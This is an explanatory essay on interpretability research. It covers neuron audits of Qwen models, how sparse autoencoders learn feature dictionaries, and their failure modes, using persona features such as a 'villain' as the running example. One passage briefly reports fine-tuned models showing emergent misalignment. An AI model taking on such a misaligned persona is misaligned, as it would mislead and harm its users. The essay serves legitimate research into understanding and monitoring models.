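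A long enough chain can connect almost any two things, so the idea needs a check beyond a plausible story. Cammarata can follow a neuron through training to see whether it passed through the intermediate steps, and he says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. If someone examines a neuron only after training, recursive generalization and an arbitrary mixture could look much the same.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

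The essay's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In recent models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron either adds its vector to the residual stream or subtracts it. Cammarata calls the two signs poles and counts them separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and around 2–4% are not yet understood.

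The 90% here and the 1.7% from 2023 measure different things. The 2023 figure was based on whether a short explanation could predict a whole neuron's activations, while the new audit judges each pole separately. It would count a neuron that responds to one concept at its positive pole and another at its negative pole as two clean poles. The result also depends on how weak an activation one counts. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and whether these count as additional concepts is a matter of judgment. Cammarata warns against treating the 90% as precise and says he kept it mainly because early readers felt lost without a number.

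### Testing neurons by what they do

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November, with Cammarata as a co-author. It examines another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture of experts. Each MLP layer in the model consists of many small networks (the experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested how many neurons matter at once by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero for each token. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. So its predictions depend mostly on a small set of strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. This doesn't by itself make a neuron monosemantic, because a neuron could fire rarely and still respond to five unrelated concepts.

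Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later ones used it, then grouped the activations by the job they did. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. But they say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways:

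- A judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the deleted neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- A model wrote new text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

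The first test is fairly easy to pass because random text hardly ever mentions Colorado, so even a rough description would do well. Passages about Utah would make a better comparison. The simulation is more convincing because a vague description would give the wrong values and the damage would remain. However, it covers only strong activations.

Goodfire isn't alone in this. Months before Goodfire's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done in a fellowship at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons write as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel.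 The neuron adds "John" in both cases, though its inputs alone make it look polysemantic. An automated description based on those inputs hadn't mentioned the name.

A neuron always adds the same vector or its negative, so a neuron that served two unrelated concepts would presumably add both at once. Shone and Dunlap found that this happened in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

### Replies to the neuron studies

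The most detailed reply so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a group that posts on the forum LessWrong as inneratom-ai. The group points out that the sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from a single model. That model also has a shared expert, which processes every token and which Goodfire left untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share the model needs to 12%.

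The group then measured 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These results are compatible with each neuron serving one function, but they make it harder to believe that such neurons would make a large model easy to understand, since someone would still have to follow hundreds of thousands of them for every token.

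They also suspect that the router makes neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only legal text, a neuron in that expert can't respond to cookery, even if its weights would allow it to. In two mixture-of-experts models, they grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router and found that the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where routing depends much less on which token it is. They also haven't finished their planned test of the 90% figure, so that estimate still rests on Goodfire's own audits.

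In another LessWrong reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results depend on. They would like to see the same tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) and on jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around its safety training). This seems a fair request, because interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail in those cases.

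Senior researchers were less enthusiastic about the essay than people online generally were, judging by comments that *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) relays from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

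### Clean neurons and persona features

The Goodfire audits examined MLP neurons, but researchers mostly look for persona features in the residual stream. The stream's coordinates aren't neurons, and each one may not mean anything on its own.

Directions in the stream may overlap even if every neuron responds to only one concept. For example, three neurons might each detect one thing (threats, sarcasm or French) and write to a stream with only two dimensions. Each neuron writes along its own vector, and three vectors in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. So when the threat neuron fires, it also changes the reading for sarcasm or for French. A real stream has thousands of dimensions, but many more neurons than that write to it.

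In the Anthropic study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) make the same argument in general form. They still regard neurons as polysemantic, but add that even if someone found a perfect set of features, the model would have to write and read them through the narrow residual stream. As a result, two features that never occur together can have a strong connection that is useless or even harmful.

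One can therefore doubt superposition in the neurons but accept it in the stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes this position for models that are using close to their full capacity. She argues that compression is much more necessary in the stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, which probably wouldn't be worth correcting. She also cites results from a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into working parts, which produced fewer parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If she is right, Cammarata's findings barely affect the case for the first part of the persona claim, that features overlap.

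A persona feature could be a composition of simpler features. A villain threatens, lies and despises people, and a model could represent one by activating a separate neuron for each of these, where each neuron responds to only one concept. A direction for "villain" in the residual stream would then be the sum of what those neurons write. Turning the direction up would strengthen all the parts together, including any that other characters share.

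Some early evidence on how neurons take part in such changes comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, some of which showed emergent misalignment, with those of the original models. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already learned in pre-training, which fits the persona account. They also found that adding a chosen neuron's output vector steered a model about as well as trained methods did. Neurons may therefore be a practical way to study personas, but showing that any one of them stands for a whole character would take a further experiment.

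## How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features

Most researchers who look for personas inside a model train an SAE instead of starting from the model's neurons. The SAE learns its own dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each direction belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent. A latent is only a candidate for a feature, because training doesn't check that the latent matches something the model represents.

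### From images to language models

The method comes from sparse coding, which describes a signal as a sum of a few items from a large collection. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed learning the collection from the data, and the idea became influential in image processing, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues recount in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Other researchers later built the idea into autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input.

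In autumn 2023, two groups published SAEs for language models, both prompted by the toy models of superposition. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues worked on small open models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP layer, mostly using an SAE with 4,096 latents. It wasn't clear whether the method would work on larger models. The following May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use, using SAEs with up to 34 million latents. A month later, Gao's team at OpenAI reported an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4.

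Training at this scale takes a lot of computing power, so many researchers rely on open releases. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. According to Shi and colleagues, training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. *Llama Scope* (2024) presents a similar set of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

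### The two matrices

Write h for an activation with m numbers, and n for the number of latents, which is usually much larger than m. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes a value for every latent:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

W_enc has one row for each latent. To compute a latent's value, the SAE subtracts a fixed vector b_dec from the activation, takes the dot product of the result with the latent's row, adds the latent's bias from b_enc, and applies a ReLU. A negative bias keeps the latent at zero unless the dot product exceeds the bias's absolute value.

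The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one latent. These columns are the SAE's estimates of the feature directions in the standard picture. Most designs fix each column's length at 1, because otherwise the SAE could make every value in z tiny and compensate with long columns.

A latent therefore has two vectors, one for reading and one for writing, and they can differ, as in the earlier example of French and dog. Bricken and colleagues found such differences in a trained SAE. Three latents for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, had similar decoder directions, but their encoder rows differed more, which helped to distinguish the latents. When Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model, the median cosine similarity between a latent's two vectors was only 0.5.

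### One training step

Training starts with a large stock of activations. Bricken and colleagues ran their language model on 40 million passages, saved the activations for 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them. Each training step used 8,192 activations. The SAE encodes and decodes each one, and the loss measures the result:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows with the total size of the latents' values. The researchers choose λ to set how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Templeton and colleagues let the decoder columns vary in length and multiplied each zᵢ in the penalty by the length of its column. Like fixing the length, this prevents training from lowering the penalty simply by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns to compensate.

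Suppose activations have two dimensions, and three latents have decoder directions of length 1 at 0°, 120° and 240°. For simplicity, the encoder rows equal the decoder directions and all biases are zero. For the input (0.9, 0.1), the three readings are 0.9, −0.36 and −0.54. After the ReLU, only latent 1 is active, with value 0.9. The reconstruction is (0.9, 0), and the squared error is 0.01.

Setting latent 1 to 0.96 and latent 2 to 0.12 gives a perfect reconstruction, but if λ is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.107. The version with one latent is slightly wrong, but its total loss is lower, at 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.100.

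The penalty also distorts the value of the latent that remains. If only latent 1 is active, with value a, the loss is

(0.9 − a)² + 0.01 + 0.1a

The total is lowest at a = 0.85, where it is 0.0975. Training can reach this minimum by lowering the latent's bias to −0.05. The latent's activation is then 0.85 instead of the best-fitting 0.9, an effect known as shrinkage. When a single latent is active, its activation always shrinks by λ/2, so weak activations shrink most in proportion. An activation that should be 0.06 would be 0.01.

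Finally, the training algorithm changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ

θ stands for any weight or bias, and η is the step size. In the example, with latent 1 still at 0.9, the gradient for its decoder direction is −2 × 0.9 × (0, 0.1) = (0, −0.18). If η is 0.1, the direction moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.018), and the SAE rescales it to length 1. This turns it about 1° towards the input, which lies at about 6°. Over many steps, the direction settles near the activations that switch the latent on. In practice, the gradient is an average over the batch, and the Adam optimiser adjusts the step sizes.

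The other two decoder directions don't move because their latents were off. A latent that is off for every input gets no updates and may stay off permanently. These dead latents made up 65% of Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, leaving about 12 million in use. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to point at activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder rows to match the decoder directions and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the SAE missed. Only 7% of their 16 million latents were dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without these measures.

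Unlike sparse recovery, the encoder doesn't search for the best combination of latents. In the example, a search would reach a loss of 0.0973 by also switching on latent 2 at about 0.015. Bricken and colleagues tried stronger methods but worried that these methods could recover features that the language model itself can't access, since its layers are about as simple as the encoder. Vompa's point about step-by-step decoding makes this reasoning less certain.

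Squared error rewards the SAE for capturing directions along which activations vary a lot, whether or not later layers use them. No part of the loss depends on what the text means or what the model does next. Shi and colleagues describe a standard SAE that assigned 593 latents to the region around one high-variance direction, even though disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An SAE that learned partly from the model's output assigned only two latents to that region. A standard SAE could therefore give a persona that strongly affects behaviour but adds little to the variance fewer latents than its effect on behaviour warrants.

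### Other ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty charges for the size of the values, but researchers mainly want to limit how many latents are active. The TopK SAE does this directly:

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_dec))

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero, and its loss is ‖h − ĥ‖². With k = 1, latent 1 in the example keeps its value of 0.9. To test for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the same latents active and computed the values that would give the best reconstruction. These were higher on average than the SAE's own values in SAEs with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so TopK must have other advantages.

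TopK assigns the same number of latents to a comma as to the key word of a complicated sentence. BatchTopK instead pools the readings for a batch of B activations and keeps the k × B largest. Each token still gets k latents on average, but some get more than others. Whether a latent is active on one token depends partly on the other tokens in the batch.

JumpReLU SAEs avoid that dependence by giving each latent a threshold θᵢ, which they learn in training. If tᵢ is the reading before the nonlinear step, then

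zᵢ = tᵢ if tᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of 0.5, a reading of 0.9 stays at 0.9. A ReLU with a bias of −0.5 would block the same weak readings but reduce 0.9 to 0.4. The penalty is on the number of active latents. That number doesn't change when a threshold moves very slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and training has to use an approximation. The Gemma Scope SAEs are of this kind.

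Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem, called absorption, in which narrow latents take over cases that a general latent should cover. Suppose a model has one feature for villains and another for comic books. On a page about a comic-book villain, an SAE can activate a single "comic-book villain" latent instead of two separate ones. Any objective that rewards sparsity encourages such narrow latents, and they can leave the general villain latent inactive on pages where it should be active. A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in nested groups, for example the first 2,000, the first 10,000 and all of them, and each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself. The smallest group can't use the narrow latents outside it, so it has to learn general concepts.

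Shi and colleagues report that the Matryoshka design cut a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 in tests on Gemma 2 2B, which used latents for the first letter of a word. The share of variance explained fell by two percentage points. In models that play board games, where the researchers knew what the features should be, the design did no better than the others. It seems promising for personas, which come in general and specific versions, but first-letter features are very different from persona features such as a villain.

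Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the latents will be easier to interpret. Gated SAEs, which separate the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its value, reconstruct activations more accurately than SAEs with a plain L1 penalty, but raters who didn't know which design they were looking at found the latents about equally easy to interpret.

### L0 and explained variance

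Two numbers usually describe an SAE's performance. L0 is the average number of latents that are active on a token. Explained variance is R² for whole activations:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Gao and colleagues report the fraction in this formula, which they call normalised error.

In each of Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs, fewer than 300 of several million latents were active on average (the L0), and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The latents did not capture the remaining variance, up to 35%, which could also contain information about a persona.

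Another test replaces the real activation with the reconstruction as the model runs and measures how much worse the model predicts text. How good the reconstruction appears depends heavily on the baseline. When Gao and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4, the SAE preserved 98.2% of the benefit of having the real activation rather than a vector of zeros. But zeroing out the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

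In principle, an SAE can also score well without helping us understand the model's concepts. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent, achieving perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1.

### Choices that matter for personas

An SAE describes only the layer it was trained on. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of their model because they expected to find abstract concepts there. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, hoping to find many features before the last layers specialise in predicting the next token. Neither team tested whether the middle is better for finding personas, but it plausibly is, because a latent close to the output might represent the words a villain is about to say rather than the villain.

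The length of the passages may also matter. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens, or a few sentences, and acknowledge that this may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. It may also be too short to establish a persona.

The rarer a concept is, the more latents an SAE needs to have one for it. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had about an even chance of having a latent if it appeared about once in N tokens, where N is the number of latents in use. N was about 12 million for their largest SAE, and a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion latents in use. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

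The tests covered single words, so applying the rule to characters is a guess. If it holds, a stock villain would easily get a latent, while an unusual character that matters only in one fine-tuned model might not. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, note that a dictionary isn't guaranteed to contain the concept someone wants to study. A missing latent doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, because several latents can identify it together. For example, latents for "large city, not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City, and several latents could identify a character in the same way.

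A wider dictionary also divides broad concepts into narrower ones. San Francisco had one latent in Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. So the number of persona latents someone finds depends partly on the size of the SAE.

Because frequency matters, the text used to train an SAE should matter too. An SAE trained on little dialogue or role-play would probably have few latents for characters. The evidence on this is thin, but one finding is encouraging. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAE on text that contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, yet one of its latents was active across many such conversations. In ordinary text, that latent was active on dialogue and on assistants of various kinds. The model normally introduced itself as an AI made by Anthropic, but when they set the latent to minus two times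 its maximum value and asked the model who it was, it replied, "I am a person who is here to help you."

This fits the view that the Assistant is built from characters in pre-training text, though a single reply is weak evidence that the latent stands for the Assistant as a whole. Asking the model about itself also activated latents for robots, ghosts and souls, being trapped, and people insincerely saying "I'm fine". Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into these activations, because a model might activate a latent for emotions while explaining that it has none. The finding also can't show that chat text is unnecessary, because a feature that appears only in chats could not have influenced this SAE's training.

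### How researchers read a latent

Training produces latents with numbers but no names, so researchers have to work out what each one represents. As with neurons, they usually begin with the passages that activate a latent most strongly. Bricken and colleagues also looked at weaker activations, because many neurons that respond to a mixture of things seem to respond to only one when they are strongly active. One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is only 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when it is strongly active. Similarly, a weak activation of a villain latent might be poor evidence that the text involves a villain.

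People can't describe millions of latents by hand, so language models write most of the descriptions. Bricken and colleagues showed Claude 49 samples of text with a latent's values marked, and asked for a short description. In a separate conversation, Claude used the description to predict the latent's values on 60 new samples. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Templeton and colleagues also had a model rate, from 0 to 3, how well a description matched each passage that activated the latent.

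These scores can be high even when a description is too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scores well because it covers every case where the unit is active, although it also covers many where the unit is inactive. Similarly, "villain" could score well for a latent that is active only on villains making threats.

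Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model, which destroys what it has learned, and trained an SAE on the result. The median latent from the shuffled model got a higher automated score than the median latent from the real one. Many of the shuffled model's latents responded to a single token, which made them easy to describe. A human rater, however, preferred the latents from the real model. A latent can therefore get a good automated score even if it doesn't represent a concept the model has learned.

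The decoder direction gives a separate clue about what a latent does. For an SAE on the residual stream, the calculation is

s = W_U dᵢ

where dᵢ is the decoder direction and W_U is the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for every token. The largest numbers in s belong to the tokens that the latent makes more likely. Bricken and colleagues did the equivalent for their MLP layer, and found that a latent active on DNA sequences favoured tokens such as "AGT" and "GCC". When Claude had only a latent's description and had to pick out the tokens it favoured, it was right 74% of the time. For neurons the figure was 58%, and guessing would give 50%.

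An SAE's training ignores these effects on the output, so when they match a latent's description, they are good evidence for it. The calculation works best in a one-layer model, where little happens between the latent and the output. In a large model, dozens of later layers may transform the direction before it affects the output, so the list of tokens is a rougher guide. A villain latent could also change the course of a whole conversation without favouring any particular next word.

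Gao and colleagues report that a large fraction of the randomly chosen activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, were not yet monosemantic enough.

### When the true directions can be recovered

Suppose a model really does write its features along fixed directions. Whether an SAE will find them is a harder question than whether a feature can be read once its direction is known, because many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. Mathematicians have proved that sparse coding finds the right one, up to the order and scale of the directions, under conditions roughly like these:

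1. Each activation is a sum of one-dimensional features, with little else in it.
2. Few features are active at once, and no two small sets of features can produce the same activation.
3. The data contain enough different combinations of features to separate them.
4. The dictionary has the right size, and training finds the best solution.

The third condition is important for personas. Suppose cruelty has the direction (1, 0) and deceit has (0, 1), and in the training text they always appear together with value 1, so the activation is always (1, 1). Separate latents for the two traits reconstruct it perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single latent along (0.707, 0.707) with value 1.41 is just as accurate and has a penalty of only 1.41λ. The SAE would therefore learn one latent for a cruel and deceitful character, even if the model has a separate feature for each trait and could use one without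 the other in another situation.

Nobody has shown that a large language model meets any of the four conditions. On the first, researchers have found that some models represent days of the week and months as circles, which a single direction can't capture. However, correlated features can also form a circle, as the months did in the toy network trained on Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues fitted their data better by assuming that some reconstruction error would remain however large the SAE became, which suggests that activations contain something other than sparse features.

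The second condition is hard to check because the true directions are unknown. Researchers can't use L0 to find out how many features are active, since they set L0 through k or λ. The third is doubtful for any group of traits that usually go together. As for the fourth, nobody knows how many features a model has, and the training problem can have many solutions. The Gemma Scope team cautions that 30 million latents wouldn't mean 30 million features.

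Shi and colleagues describe a proof that a variant of the SAE recovers the true features, provided the activations come from a specified mathematical model. According to another analysis, an SAE's best possible solutions match the true features only when those features are extremely sparse. Neither result proves that SAEs fail on real models, where the conditions might hold well enough for some features and not for others. A latent with a convincing label may or may not match a true feature, so researchers have to test each latent separately.

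## When a learned latent is not a feature of the network

A latent labelled "villain" might help to detect villains without playing any part in how the model imitates one. Detecting and causing are different claims, and they need different tests. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, which for a villain would look like this:

1. Representation. Some decoder predicts from the activation whether the text involves a villain, and does better than a guess that ignores the activation.
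2. Accessibility. A decoder of a stated kind, such as a linear one, reads the villain feature to within a stated error.
3. Identification. The latent's direction is the one along which the model writes the feature, apart from its sign and length.
4. Substitution. The model behaves the same when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation.
5. Causal use. Changing the feature changes behaviour by the route the researchers propose.
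6. Mechanistic faithfulness. An account built from features correctly predicts the results of experiments that nobody used to build it.

A latent can pass a test high on the list but fail one above it. For example, steering with a blend of three features could reliably change behaviour, although the blend isn't a feature. A latent should therefore pass at least the tests of identification and causal use before it counts as a feature the network uses. Substitution tests a whole SAE and provides little evidence about any one latent.

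A latent can also match a feature's direction and still fail to detect the feature. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data in which the decoder directions of 22 latents closely matched known features. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 were inactive whenever their feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a degraded SAE.

### Splitting

A wider SAE often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, as happened with San Francisco. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in a Gemma Scope SAE, where one latent responded to a lowercase "l" at the start of a word and another to a capital "L". To detect splits, they fit a classifier to the best single latent, then to the best two, and so on. They count an extra latent as part of a split if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and takes both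 misses and false alarms into account.)

The split between "l" and "L" is harmless, since both latents are easy to find and understand. But an SAE can split a feature that has no finer parts. Shi and colleagues describe a test on data with only two features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. For every penalty weight up to about 7, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents. So ten villain latents in an SAE don't show that the model has ten villain features.

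Latents can also be compounds. Chanin and colleagues note that when researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first, it split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

### Absorption

The sparsity penalty causes absorption, in which narrow latents take over cases from a general one. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word short" along two perpendicular directions, each with value 1. On the word "short", one latent pointing halfway between them incurs a smaller penalty than two separate latents, as in the earlier example of cruelty and deceit. The SAE can still use its "starts with S" latent for other words, as long as that latent's encoder row subtracts the activation along the "short" direction.

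Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but was off for "short", where a latent for that word was on instead. The "short" latent's direction had about a fifth of the main latent's cosine similarity with a linear probe for S, but it was about five times as active, so it added about as much of the S direction to the activation. Switching it off sharply lowered the model's score for the letter S, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe. This is strong evidence that the model was using the "short" latent's contribution to spell the word.

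Shi and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, with the highest average rate at about 35% of the words that the probe classified correctly. They caution that the rates depend on three thresholds they set by hand, that the test covers only first letters, and that it doesn't work in roughly the last third of the model.

Absorption matters a lot for anyone using a latent as an alarm, because a villain latent could never activate on one kind of villain even if all its top examples involve villains.

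### Hedging

Making an SAE narrower reduces absorption but causes a different problem. When an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, it mixes correlated features into the latents it has. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces this mixing to the reconstruction error.

One analysis used an SAE with one latent and two features at right angles. Suppose the features are cruelty and deceit, and that 30% of inputs are only cruel, 10% are both cruel and deceitful, and the rest are neither. A latent that points exactly along cruelty misses the deceit, so its average squared error is 0.1. Turning it about 17° towards deceit lowers the error to 0.07, because it captures some of the deceit while becoming only slightly wrong about inputs that are only cruel. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the mixing here, because the mixed latent is active on exactly the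 same inputs as the pure one.

When two features rarely occur together, the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other. For example, a villain latent might contain a little "not polite", so steering with it would make the model ruder as well as more villainous.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it further. Then they measured how much more the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones than along random directions. If each old latent had represented a single feature, adding new latents shouldn't have changed it. The movement was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it didn't disappear even with 65,536.

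Shi and colleagues point out that the model itself may merge correlated features, as the toy networks did when they lacked the capacity to represent them separately. In that case, an SAE latent that mixes those features describes the model correctly.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If an SAE's latents were simply the model's own features, training from different random weights should produce the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed and paired their latents to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each for Pythia 160M, a small model, shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072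 latents, the figure was 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the others.

Some unmatched latents had good descriptions. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. So a clear label doesn't show that a second training run would produce the same latent. The percentages depend on the SAE. Latents matched across training runs more often in SAEs with an L1 penalty than in TopK SAEs. Shi and colleagues cite a pair of SAEs with 3,072 latents each in which 94% of one SAE's latents had a close match in the other, though by a looser measure.

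*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers an explanation. The latents that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they lie in subspaces (such as a plane within a larger space) that do reappear. One SAE might cover a plane with latents for "cruel" and "deceitful", and another with "cruel and deceitful" and "cruel but honest". Both would have found the right plane, but their choice of axes would be arbitrary. If a second team can't reproduce a persona latent, it may be worth checking whether they can reproduce the subspace.

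### What no latent explains

The residual, h − ĥ, is the part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. In one analysis that Shi and colleagues describe, a linear function of the activation predicted the residual with an R² between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the SAE, so the residual isn't just noise. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. If the trend across a set of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B continues, about 19% of the variance will stay unexplained however many latents are added, though nobody has tested SAEs wide enough to confirm this.

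A small share of the variance can have a large effect on behaviour. In another experiment from the survey, researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a part that strongly affects the model's choice of words and a remainder. The first part held 6–7% of the variance. When they replaced this part of one concept with the same part of another, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. When they replaced the remainder instead, it appeared in 5%. An SAE could therefore explain 90% of the variance and still miss much of what makes a model act like a villain.

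### SAEs whose directions stay near their random start

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers usually judge SAEs by indirect scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how much these scores depend on what an SAE has learned.

The first experiment used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Crowding can't fully explain these results, because when every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. The layer may still be unrealistically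 crowded, since the earlier estimate of √(k/m) gives a typical interference of about 0.45.

Next they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, holding part of each SAE at or near random values. The table shows scores for the BatchTopK design. The detection test uses a single latent to recognise a concept such as a profession or a language, and guessing scores 0.50. The editing test swaps latent values between entities such as Paris and Tokyo. After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

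| SAE | Explained variance | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder rows fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated descriptions also did almost equally well, scoring 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their start. People are also easily convinced that a direction is meaningful. Shi and colleagues recount an older study of the language model BERT, in which annotators found a pattern in the top examples for 82% of random directions and 80% of the model's own coordinates, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences.

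A convincing label or a good detection score is weak evidence that a latent corresponds to one of the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

However, the control is less damaging than it first looks. "Near" the random start means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which lets a direction turn by up to 37°. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, so turning 37° towards that feature raises their cosine similarity to about 0.6, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. When the decoder was fixed completely, the editing score fell to 0.55, and even those SAEs still trained their encoders. Across three sites in two models, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

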